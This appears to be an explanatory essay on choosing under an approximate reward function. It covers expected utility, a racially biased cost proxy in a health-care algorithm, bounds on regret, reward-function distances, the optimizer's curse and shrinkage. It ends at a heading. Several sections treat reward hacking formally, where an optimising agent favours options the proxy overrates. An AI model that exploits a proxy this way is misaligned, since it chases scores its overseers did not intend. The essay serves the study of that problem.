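# Decision-making with an approximate reward function

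## What it means to act on an approximate reward function

A reward function gives each possible result of a decision a number for how good that result is. Economists and philosophers usually call it a utility function. "Reward" is the term used in reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science in which machines learn by trial and error to get high scores. In textbook problems, the decision-maker is given this function. In practice, the true reward, which scores results by how good they actually are, is seldom available. People and machines instead use a proxy reward, a formula someone wrote or an estimate someone fitted to data, which differs from the true reward in ways nobody fully knows. Deciding with an approximate reward function means choosing well despite those differences.

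American health systems face the problem when they decide which patients with complex needs get a place in programmes of extra help. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied one such system, where a commercial algorithm scored every patient using the previous year's insurance claims. The health system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their own doctor for a decision. It was trying to find the patients with the greatest need for care, but the score predicted how much each patient would cost over the coming year.

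Cost was a plausible proxy for health needs, because sicker people mostly cost more. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* quotes Ziad Obermeyer himself calling cost "a very efficient way to summarize how many health care needs someone has". The score also predicted cost accurately. According to figures reproduced in Autor's MIT lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (2025), Black patients at the median score went on to cost 5,147 dollars and White patients 4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less, because they received less care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

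Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a corrected list to see how much this had changed the original. They replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those picked automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The health system had followed the plug-in rule, which is to treat the proxy reward as the true reward and choose whatever scores highest.

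### The standard rule and where its numbers come from

Decision theory's standard advice is to maximise expected utility. The agent lists the outcomes that an act might lead to, multiplies the utility of each by its probability, adds up, and picks the act with the largest total:

$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $A$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of that outcome.

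The best act depends on the numbers in $U$, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* shows. Someone is going for a long walk, and the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying an umbrella is worth 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 if it rains and 10 if it stays dry. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so she should take it. Now suppose her order of preference stays the same, but carrying the umbrella is worth 4, and leaving it is worth 2 in the rain and 8 in the dry. Taking it has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. A proxy can therefore rank every outcome correctly and still lead to the wrong act, because the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes also have to be right. The only changes to $U$ that never affect which act is best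 are positive linear ones, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and then add the same constant to each.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how such numbers could be derived from a person's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains their method with three holidays. A traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, so Cardiff gets 1 and Amsterdam gets 0. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok is worth 3/4.

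Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function of this sort represents a person's preferences over lotteries exactly when those preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: her comparisons never run in a circle.
- Continuity: for any three options, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the middle one.
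- Independence: mixing the same third prize, at the same odds, into two lotteries does not change which she prefers.

In their theory, the probabilities are given as part of the lotteries. Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954. His agent has preferences over acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the preferences satisfy his axioms, they determine a single probability function along with the utilities.

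Both theorems start with preferences and derive utilities from them. The traveller's $U$ summarizes the preferences she already has, so it isn't an estimate of anything. Neither theory specifies how an agent should act when its utility function might be wrong. I don't consider this a fault in the mathematics, which addresses a different question, but it leaves out cases like the hospital's.

A reward function can be wrong in several ways. A designer may be unable to spell out the preferences she wants a machine's reward function to capture. If utility measures which outcomes are objectively better, as the philosopher John Broome holds, a person can also be mistaken about it. It is also doubtful that preferences must be complete, meaning that a person can compare any two outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether anyone should have to be able to compare two more people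 learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that a person could fill in the missing comparisons without violating the other conditions on preferences. There are usually many ways to do this, and each gives a different utility function. One reply is that expected utility theory already handles these problems, because the agent can average over the functions that might be true, but that proposal has problems too.

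### What will happen, and how good it is

In Savage's theory, the agent is uncertain only about the state of the world. Engineering texts still tend to make this assumption. For example, *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification*, lecture notes from July 2026, addresses what an agent must know about a hidden state to act optimally, and takes the utility of each action in each state as given.

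In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model two unknowns, whereas Savage models one. The environment determines how likely each outcome is under each policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each situation. The true reward determines what each outcome is worth. The agent learns the environment and then picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. They also assume that, given the true reward, the proxy is statistically independent of the environment, which means that whoever built the proxy could not tailor it to the particular environment the agent would face.

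Resolving the two uncertainties takes different kinds of data. At the end of the year, a hospital knows exactly what each patient cost, so it is no longer uncertain about the forecast. It still does not know whether cost was the right measure of need. To answer that, Obermeyer and colleagues needed other data, such as blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function.

Marklund and colleagues prove that if the designer sends the agent a message of fixed length, written in code or as a record of people choosing between pairs of outcomes, the resulting proxy can carry no more bits of information about the true reward than there are bits in the message. So a designer who has complicated preferences and sends a short message will end up with an approximation, however clever the agent is.

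### Noise and misspecification

Reward error is the proxy reward minus the true reward for a given option, or for a given state and action. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines the gap the same way and uses "reward hacking" for cases where the proxy is far higher than the true reward. Errors in this direction attract a maximiser most, because an inflated score makes a poor option look best.

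It helps to split the error in two:

$$\text{proxy reward}=\text{true reward}+b+\varepsilon$$

The term $\varepsilon$ is noise, which averages to zero over repeated estimates of the same option. The term $b$ is misspecification, the systematic error, which is the same in every estimate. Suppose a plan is truly worth 5, but the panels that score it all overlook a side effect that lowers its value by 2. Their scores then scatter around 7, with a standard deviation of 3, for example. Averaging the scores of nine independent panels cuts the standard deviation to 1, and adding more panels would cut it further, but the average would still converge to 7.

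Even when every estimate is unbiased, noise tends to make the option with the highest estimate turn out worse than estimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse, and *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) reports the same pattern in programs that learn from a fixed set of data. More measurement of the same kind reduces the noise but does not correct misspecification.

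*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) sorts systematic errors by how they arise, using road traffic as an example. In misweighting, the proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong weights, as when a city cares about both commuting time and hard acceleration, which raises emissions, but its formula gives one of them too little weight. In ontological misspecification, the proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea. In scope misspecification, the proxy uses the right quantity but measures it in too few places, as when a city monitors speeds only on highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets.

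The hospital's error looks ontological to me, because it used spending as a proxy for illness. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The cost score illustrates why, since it passed the obvious check of comparing predicted costs with actual costs for both Black and White patients.

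### What the agent knows about the true reward

How the agent should choose depends on what it knows beyond the proxy. The most it could reasonably have is a probability distribution over reward functions, which lists candidates for the true reward and gives a probability for each. Marklund and colleagues work in this setting, since they treat the true reward as a random variable.

Often nobody can justify the probabilities assigned to candidate reward functions. The agent may then have only a reward set, which lists the functions it considers possible without giving their probabilities. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) derive a training method that maximises worst-case reward for an agent that is uncertain about the true reward.

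Sometimes an agent lacks even a credible list of candidate reward functions but has a base policy, a known way of behaving whose results are acceptable. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Nobody could write down everything that matters about a grid, but the utility company knows how well its staff run it today, and it keeps that level of performance if the agent does nothing. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) pairs such a base policy with a proxy that has only some known degree of correlation with the true reward.

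### Terms for decisions that unfold over time

Many of the rules for handling reward error come from reinforcement learning, where an agent acts repeatedly. For example, a commuter's policy might be to catch the bus when it rains and cycle when it is dry. Each day brings some reward, and the total over time is the return. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ days ahead by $\gamma^t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards of 1 on each of three days, starting today, give a return of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71.

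The occupancy measure records how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there. If it rains on three days in ten, independently of the day before, the commuter's occupancy measure is 0.3 for "rain, bus", 0.7 for "dry, cycle" and 0 for "dry, bus". The policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for these pairs, each multiplied by its occupancy, apart from a constant factor. A very wrong reward for taking the bus on dry days therefore does no harm while the commuter never does so, but it starts to matter once a new policy has her doing it. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* accordingly measures how misaligned a policy is by averaging the size of the reward error over the states and actions that the policy visits.

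Regret is the best achievable true reward minus the true reward of the option chosen. If the walker's true utilities are those in the first version of the umbrella example but she decides using those in the second, she leaves the umbrella at home. Her expected reward is then 4 instead of the 5 she could have had, so her regret is 1.

Two further quantities measure how far a policy $\pi$ has moved from a base policy $\pi_0$. For a single choice among actions $a$ they are

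$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},\qquad \chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a\frac{(\pi(a)-\pi_0(a))^2}{\pi_0(a)}$$

The left-hand expression is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence and the other is the chi-squared divergence. Both are zero when the policies agree, but the chi-squared divergence is much larger when the new policy often takes actions that used to be rare. Suppose a commuter who took a taxi one day in a hundred now takes one every other day. The KL divergence is about 1.6 and the chi-squared divergence about 24. If she had taken a taxi only one day in a thousand before, they would be about 2.8 and 249.

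### The four-plan table

A small invented example shows how decision rules differ. A planner must choose one of four plans. She knows what each plan will lead to but not how good the results are, and she has three candidates for the true reward function. Each entry in the table is the plan's value if that column's function is the true one.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that this is the true reward | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
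| Plan A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Plan B | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Plan C | 10 | 4 | −20 |
| Plan D | 6 | 6 | 2 |

R3 might, for example, count a serious harm that R1 leaves out and that plan C causes. A planner with only a reward set would have the same twelve scores but not the row of probabilities.

The table also assumes that a point is worth the same in every column. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not justify this assumption, because it leaves the zero and unit of each utility function arbitrary. Anyone who builds such a table for a real decision has to argue for the assumption separately.

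The planner's proxy reward is R1. Under the plug-in rule, the planner compares plans using R1 alone and picks plan C, which is worth 10 if R1 is the true reward, 4 if R2 is, and −20 if R3 is.

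## How much a given error in the reward can cost

In the four-plan table, the planner's choice of plan C has a regret of 2 if R2 is the true reward, because plan D is worth 6 and plan C is worth 4. If R3 is the true reward, the regret is 24, because plan A is worth 4 and plan C is worth −20. The planner can't calculate her regret without knowing which function is true, but she can bound it if she knows how large the reward error might be.

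### One decision

Suppose the proxy reward $\hat R$ is within $e$ of the true reward $R$ for every option. Let $\hat a$ be the option with the highest proxy reward and $a^*$ the option with the highest true reward. The plug-in rule, which chooses $\hat a$, then loses at most $2e$. The proof has three steps:

1. $R(a^*)\le \hat R(a^*)+e$, because the proxy understates the best option by at most $e$.
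2. $\hat R(a^*)\le \hat R(\hat a)$, because $\hat a$ has the highest proxy reward.
3. $\hat R(\hat a)\le R(\hat a)+e$, because the proxy overstates the chosen option by at most $e$.

Together these give $R(a^*)-R(\hat a)\le 2e$. No smaller bound holds in general. If two plans have true rewards of 10 and 8, and $e$ is 1, both can score 9 on the proxy, and the planner may pick the worse one. By the same reasoning, if the top option leads all the others by more than $2e$ on the proxy, it is the best.

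The proof uses only the errors at two options, the chosen one and the best one. R1 and R3 differ by 30 on plan C, so if R3 is the true reward, $e$ is 30 and the bound is 60. But they agree on plan A, the best plan under R3, so the planner can lose at most 30.

How she finds $e$ depends on the kind of error. She can estimate the size of noise by repeating her measurements, but normally distributed noise has no upper limit, so any $e$ holds only with some probability. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 1, four independent scores all fall within 2.5 of the truth about 95% of the time. For a thousand scores, $e$ must be about 4 to hold with the same probability. To bound misspecification, she needs an argument about what the proxy could have left out, or a separate measurement of the true reward.

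### A long run of decisions

Now suppose the agent acts every day, with discount factor $\gamma$, and the proxy is within $e$ of the true reward for every state and action. The error in any policy's return is then at most

$$e+\gamma e+\gamma^2 e+\dots=\frac{e}{1-\gamma}$$

If we treat each policy as a single option, the earlier proof applies, and the regret is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$.

If daily rewards are between 0 and 1, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.1$, the highest possible return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and the plug-in policy can lose up to 0.2/0.01 = 20. This is a fifth of the maximum, the same share as in a single decision with the same reward range and $e$.

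Many learning programs estimate the long-run value of each action, assuming the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and take the action with the highest estimate instead of planning with the reward function directly. In 1994 Satinder Singh and Richard Yee proved that if these estimates are all within $\varepsilon$ of the correct values, the agent loses at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If the estimates are for states instead of actions, the bound is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

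The first formula looks the same as the one for reward error, but here $\varepsilon$ is an error in the whole return, which in the example runs from 0 to 100. Even an error of 0.1 on that scale can reduce the return by 20. Suppose doing a job today is worth 50 and putting it off until tomorrow is worth 49.8. With errors of 0.1, both can look worth 49.9, so the agent may put the job off. Tomorrow it faces the same choice with the same errors. If it always delays, it loses 0.2 every day, for a discounted total of 20. An agent that planned with a slightly wrong reward function would be less likely to make this mistake, because it would compare whole policies, including the policy of never doing the job.

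### Errors in rare states

*Correlated Proxies* notes that research on robust planning has assumed that the proxy is within a fixed constant $e$ of the true reward for every state and action. Few real proxies meet this condition with a small $e$, since a single state where the proxy is far off is enough to make $e$ large.

A warehouse's proxy reward might be accurate except on days when someone blocks the fire door, when it is 50 points too high. If staff block the door one day in a thousand, the average error is 0.05 points a day. If a new policy speeds up loading by blocking the door every other day, the average error rises to 25 points a day, although the proxy has not changed. The average measured under the original policy therefore greatly underestimates the error under the new one. The uniform bound uses $e = 50$ for both policies, so it is valid but far too loose for the original one.

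Reward functions learned from data have this problem too. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that good results on test data show only that the function is accurate on similar data, and optimising the function changes which situations arise. Training an agent on the learned function and watching how it behaves is not a reliable test either. In an example from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020), a user likes state A best, then B, then C, but the agent learns the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A and looks well trained, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the state the user likes least.

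### Distances between reward functions

Another approach is to compare the reward functions themselves, but the numerical distance between them does not show whether they lead to different decisions. Multiplying a reward function by a million changes its values greatly without changing any decision. Multiplying it by a millionth and by minus a millionth gives two functions that are almost identical numerically but rank all policies in opposite orders.

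A useful distance should therefore ignore harmless rescaling. It should also ignore potential shaping, which assigns a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. Over a long path, each later state's potential is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't affect this term because $s_0$ is the starting state.

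Gleave and colleagues built a distance called EPIC that ignores both changes. It first puts each function into a standard form that removes any shaping. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standardised functions over a chosen sample of transitions, the coverage distribution, and converts it to a distance:

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, 1 for exact opposites and about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones.

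A one-off choice has no shaping to remove. If we give the four plans in the table equal weight, R1 has a correlation of −0.17 with R2 and −0.92 with R3, so the distances are 0.77 and 0.98. The planner can conclude from either distance that her proxy is poor. But she can't work out from them that choosing plan C loses 2 points if R2 is true and 24 if R3 is, because the distances ignore the scale of the rewards.

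Gleave and colleagues also proved that the regret from optimising $R_B$ when $R_A$ is the true reward is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A,R_B)$$

where $\lVert R_A\rVert_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward's values. The constant $K$ brings back the problem of rare states. It has to be large enough that $K$ times each transition's share of the coverage distribution is at least the probability of that transition, at any time, under the best policy for either function. If blocking the fire door makes up a thousandth of the sample, and the new policy blocks it half the time, $K$ must be at least 500. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the number multiplying $\lVert R_A\rVert_2 D$ is then 800,000, so the bound is informative only when the distance is minute.

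Skalse and colleagues object that this bound compares the regret with the size of the reward function, rather than with how much return was available to lose. They also show that EPIC can give a positive distance between two reward functions that rank every policy identically. Their family of distances, STARC, removes one more harmless change, which moves reward between an action's possible results without altering its expected reward. It then rescales each function to a standard size and measures the distance between them.

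STARC distances are zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order. They also give upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, measured as a fraction of the range of achievable returns. Geometrically, they are equivalent to the angle between the two functions after removing differences that change every policy's return by the same amount.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in randomly generated problems with 32 states and 4 actions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with actual regret, and a STARC distance using the same norm had a correlation of 0.856. In a simulated robot-arm task, they had to estimate the distance by sampling. The estimate was about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance was 0, and about 1.71 between the true reward and its negative. The estimates put the functions in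 a sensible order, but their sizes were unreliable.

EPIC's one remaining advantage is that it doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so its bound covers environments the agent has not yet encountered. A more basic limitation of both distances is that a decision-maker would need the true reward to calculate how far her proxy is from it. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned reward functions with each other and putting more trust in large clusters, where several methods have reached similar answers. That seems reasonable for errors peculiar to one method, but methods trained on the same flawed data could easily make the same mistake.

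### Proxies that can never mislead

A stricter requirement is that switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward should never lower the true reward. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, with a true reward of 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If one option cleans more of those two rooms than another, its true reward can't be lower, because the other option can make up at most 1 by cleaning the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic (true reward 1) above cleaning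 both the bedroom and the kitchen (true reward 2).

Even the first proxy ranks some policies in the wrong order once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing, while another always cleans only the kitchen. Their proxy rewards are 0.5 and 0, but their true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens to every nontrivial proxy. Suppose neither function is constant and the two never strictly disagree. Then one policy is best under both, and another is worst under both. The agent can toss a weighted coin at the start, following the best policy with probability $\lambda$ and the worst otherwise. Any other policy has the same true return as this mixture with some $\lambda=\alpha$, and the same proxy return as the mixture with some $\lambda=\beta$. If $\alpha$ were smaller than $\beta$, a mixture with $\lambda$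 between them would have a higher true return than the policy but a lower proxy return. If $\alpha$ were larger, the reverse would hold. Either case would be a strict disagreement, so $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must be equal for every policy. The proxy return is therefore the true return multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant.

That argument needs policies that can remember the coin toss. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the ordering of policies without memory, even when the set includes only policies with close to the best proxy score. An agent therefore can't avoid the problem by considering only policies that do well on the proxy.

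They show that unhackable proxies that rank policies differently from the true reward exist if the agent has only finitely many policies to choose from, as with the cleaning robot that never acts at random. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a detail of this theorem, which fails if the policies' occupancy measures all lie on one line. For example, if there are only two policies and they differ in true reward, any proxy that isn't indifferent between them ranks them either the same way as the true reward or the opposite way. The paper also extends the analysis to agents that have the right reward function but wrongly predict the effects of their actions. Reversals are again unavoidable on large sets of policies, and in this case even a finite set doesn't guarantee that they can be avoided.

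The definition is very demanding, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge, because it counts a reversal even if no realistic training process would reach the policies involved. Their example is an agent that would have to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. *Correlated Proxies* calls the requirement clearly too restrictive and asks for correlation instead. The definition also ignores the size of the loss. A proxy that is within 0.01 of the true reward everywhere is almost always hackable, yet using it for a single decision can't lose more than 0.02 of true reward. The theorem rules out proxies that never mislead, but many proxies may still be good enough.

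### Errors that do no harm

Large errors in the reward sometimes do not lead to worse decisions. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Bad Values but Good Behavior*, study this in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms and learns their average rewards. In their simplest example, two arms have average rewards of 20 and 18. The agent wrongly assumes that the first arm's average reward is exactly three times the second's, and fits the best model it can under that assumption.

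Suppose the first arm pays 20 and the second pays 18, but the agent's estimate for the first is always three times its estimate for the second. Whatever mixture of data the agent collects, its estimate for the second arm falls between 6.7 and 18. Even the best such model is wrong by at least 8.5 on one of the arms, while the arms differ by only 2. The uniform bound, which is twice that error, would allow a loss of 17 per round, but the agent always chooses the first arm and loses nothing. If the arms paid 18 and 20 instead, the same agent would keep choosing the first and lose 2 every round.

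Banerjee and Gopalan call a problem robust if the fitted model ranks the truly best arm first no matter how often the agent has sampled each arm. They prove that two standard algorithms, epsilon-greedy and LinUCB, have total regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds on such problems. Epsilon-greedy usually takes the arm that looks best and occasionally tries one at random. LinUCB favours arms whose rewards are still uncertain, and its result also requires that the problem not be on the edge of the robust region. Worst-case results for misspecified models give regret proportional to $T$ rather than $\sqrt{T}$, which is only 100 over 10,000 rounds. However, the agent can't confirm that a problem is robust without knowing something about the true rewards.

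An error can even help if the optimiser is imperfect. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse policy-gradient training, the usual way to train language models with rewards. In their simplest case, training changes the score that determines an output's probability at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\bigl(\hat R(y)-\bar R\bigr)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the output's current probability and $\bar R$ is the average proxy reward at that point. Likely outputs therefore change fastest.

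In one experiment by Shang and colleagues, the best output has a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the best output starts with a probability of 0.001 and the mediocre one with 0.2, the formula pushes the model towards the mediocre output about 176 times as strongly as towards the best one. The model soon produces the mediocre output almost every time, which leaves it little to learn from, and training stalls. When the mediocre output was wrongly given a reward of −1, the model learned to produce the best one directly. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by this error can be arbitrarily long if the best output is rare enough at the start.

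A proxy that never ranks a worse output above a better one can still slow training down. Shang and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to meet two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. Only a response that met both counted as correct. When one constraint was much easier at first, giving half a point for meeting each one could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only fully correct responses could teach it both. In some other cases, half-points worked better.

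These results concern the speed of training, so an agent that could find the exact best option would gain nothing from a wrong reward. The proofs also assume a single prompt, exact gradients and a very simple model, and they do not establish that errors on rare outputs are safe in general. Shang and colleagues prove that such errors barely affect training if the outputs are rare enough initially, but the initial probability their proof requires shrinks exponentially as training gets longer.

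It is also hard to predict which errors will matter. Shang and colleagues adjusted the standard accuracy score for reward models so that it no longer penalised mistakes likely to be harmless. They trained each of four language models with 13 reward models. The adjusted score usually predicted improvement better than the standard one, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Utilities from nearly consistent preferences

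In one setting, a uniform bound follows from facts about the decision-maker's preferences. Real preferences often violate von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. In *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, Chambers and Echenique (2026) ask what happens when preferences nearly satisfy those conditions.

Their example is a version of the Allais paradox. Most people prefer 3,000 dollars for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. Most also prefer a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If 0 dollars has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that $U(3000)$ is greater than $0.8\,U(4000)$, and the second implies that it is smaller. But the conflict is slight. Using a standard psychological model of such choices, Chambers and Echenique calculate that raising the 25% chance to 27% would reverse the second preference.

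They use this kind of adjustment to define a measure of inconsistency, $\varepsilon$, the largest shift in probabilities needed to repair her valuations of mixed lotteries. They prove that if there are $d+1$ possible prizes, some expected utility function lies within $d\varepsilon$ of a function that represents her actual preferences, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Here the expected utility function approximates preferences that no expected utility function could represent exactly.

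With three prizes and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, the gap is below 0.04. By the proof for a single decision, someone who acts on the expected utility function loses less than 0.08, as measured by her actual preferences. But an $\varepsilon$ of 0.02 is enough to reconcile only the four lotteries in the example with expected utility. Across all probabilities of winning a single prize, the psychological model differs from expected utility by up to 0.1, which would allow a loss of 0.2. The general bound on the gap also weakens as the number of prizes grows. With 51 prizes and the same $\varepsilon$, it reaches 1, the whole length of the scale.

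Chambers and Echenique prove similar results for choices where the probabilities are unknown, but these results don't apply to people who judge each option by its expected value under the least favourable of several probability distributions. These people's departures from expected utility grow in proportion to the stakes, so no fixed $e$ covers every choice they might face.

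## Correcting noisy value estimates before choosing

A bound on the reward error allows for the worst case. When the error is only noise, a planner can also work out the average error, which is not zero for the option she chooses. This bias, called the optimizer's curse, arises because the option with the highest estimate is often one whose error happened to be positive. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect and proposed a correction.

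Smith and Winkler's simplest case has three projects, each worth zero. An analyst's estimate of each is unbiased, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a planner who picks the top project expects 0.85 and gets 0. They call this shortfall the expected disappointment. It differs from regret, which is zero here because the other two projects are no better.

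The general proof is short. With $\hat a$ again the option that has the highest estimate and $a^*$ the truly best one,

$$\hat R(\hat a)-R(\hat a)\;\ge\;\hat R(\hat a)-R(a^*)\;\ge\;\hat R(a^*)-R(a^*)$$

The first inequality holds because no option has a higher true reward than $a^*$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $\hat a$. The last expression is the error in the estimate of $a^*$. It averages zero because which option is $a^*$ doesn't depend on the estimates, so the disappointment on the left averages at least zero. The errors don't have to be normal or independent for this to hold.

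### How large the disappointment is

The disappointment grows with the number of options, though more and more slowly. With equal true values and independent normal noise, Smith and Winkler put it at 0.56 standard deviations for two options, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) quotes a textbook figure of about 2 for thirty options. For a thousand options, it is about 3.2.

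It shrinks when the options really differ, because the best one then wins more often on merit. Smith and Winkler's article understated how much disappointment remains, owing to an error in their simulation, and their *Correction* (2007) gives new figures. These are for three options whose true values are evenly spaced, again with a noise standard deviation of 1:

| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
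|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

At a gap of 1, the original article had 0.22 instead of 0.54.

Errors do less damage when the options share them. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the planner picks it. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the top estimate is right on average. Rival plans for developing an oil field are close to this case when they all rely on the same estimate of the amount of oil.

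Normal noise is far from the worst case. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) cites a bound for noise of any shape. With $n$ equally noisy options, the highest estimate exceeds the best true value by at most $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations on average. For ten options, the bound is 3 standard deviations, about twice the figure for normal noise. Heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are not very rare, causes further problems for an agent that optimises hard.

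### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the true reward and combine it with what the planner knew beforehand. Suppose she knows that the true rewards of plans like these follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$. This is her prior. She then receives an estimate $x$ with normal noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, its standard error. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of a true reward $r$, given $x$, is proportional to

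$$\exp\left(-\frac{(r-m)^2}{2\tau^2}-\frac{(x-r)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

This is another normal distribution, so its mean is at its peak, where the derivative of the exponent is zero:

$$\frac{r-m}{\tau^2}=\frac{x-r}{\sigma^2}$$

Solving for $r$ gives the posterior mean:

$$m+w\,(x-m),\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

Statisticians call this shrinkage because it moves every estimate towards the prior mean $m$. The weight $w$ is close to 1 for a precise estimate, which hardly moves, and close to 0 for a very noisy one, which ends up near $m$.

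Correcting noisy estimates can reverse a choice. Suppose the values of a town's possible transport plans have a prior mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The estimate for a bridge, from a quick study, is 12 with a standard error of 6. The estimate for a ferry, from a thorough study, is 9 with a standard error of 1. If the prior and the errors are normally distributed, the corrected values are 6.4 for the bridge and 8.6 for the ferry, so the ferry becomes the better choice.

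- Bridge: $w$ = 9/(9 + 36) = 0.2, so the posterior mean is 5 + 0.2 × 7 = 6.4.
- Ferry: $w$ = 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so the posterior mean is 5 + 0.9 × 4 = 8.6.

The plug-in rule picks the bridge, but the ferry has the higher expected reward. The bridge would come out ahead only if the quick study's estimate for it were above 23. The bridge's true reward is still uncertain, so there is about a 22% chance that it is better than the ferry. Shrinkage doesn't penalise the bridge for this uncertainty, because the posterior mean is the planner's best guess, whereas a lower confidence bound subtracts a margin.

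If the prior is right, the expected disappointment from choosing the plan with the highest posterior mean is zero. One reader of Muehlhauser's article objected that these adjusted figures are also estimates, so choosing the highest should bring the optimizer's curse back. But an unbiased estimate is correct on average for a given true reward, which the planner doesn't know, while the posterior mean is correct on average given the estimates she has. Which plan comes top depends only on those estimates, so she learns nothing more about a plan's true reward from the fact that it came top.

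If every plan has the same prior and every estimate has the same standard error, $w$ is the same for every plan and the ranking cannot change. With a standard error of 3, for example, estimates of 7, 9 and 13 become 6, 7 and 9. The planner chooses the same plan as before but expects 9 from it instead of 13. If the plan costs 10, the correction changes her decision, because she should then do nothing.

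### Passing a threshold

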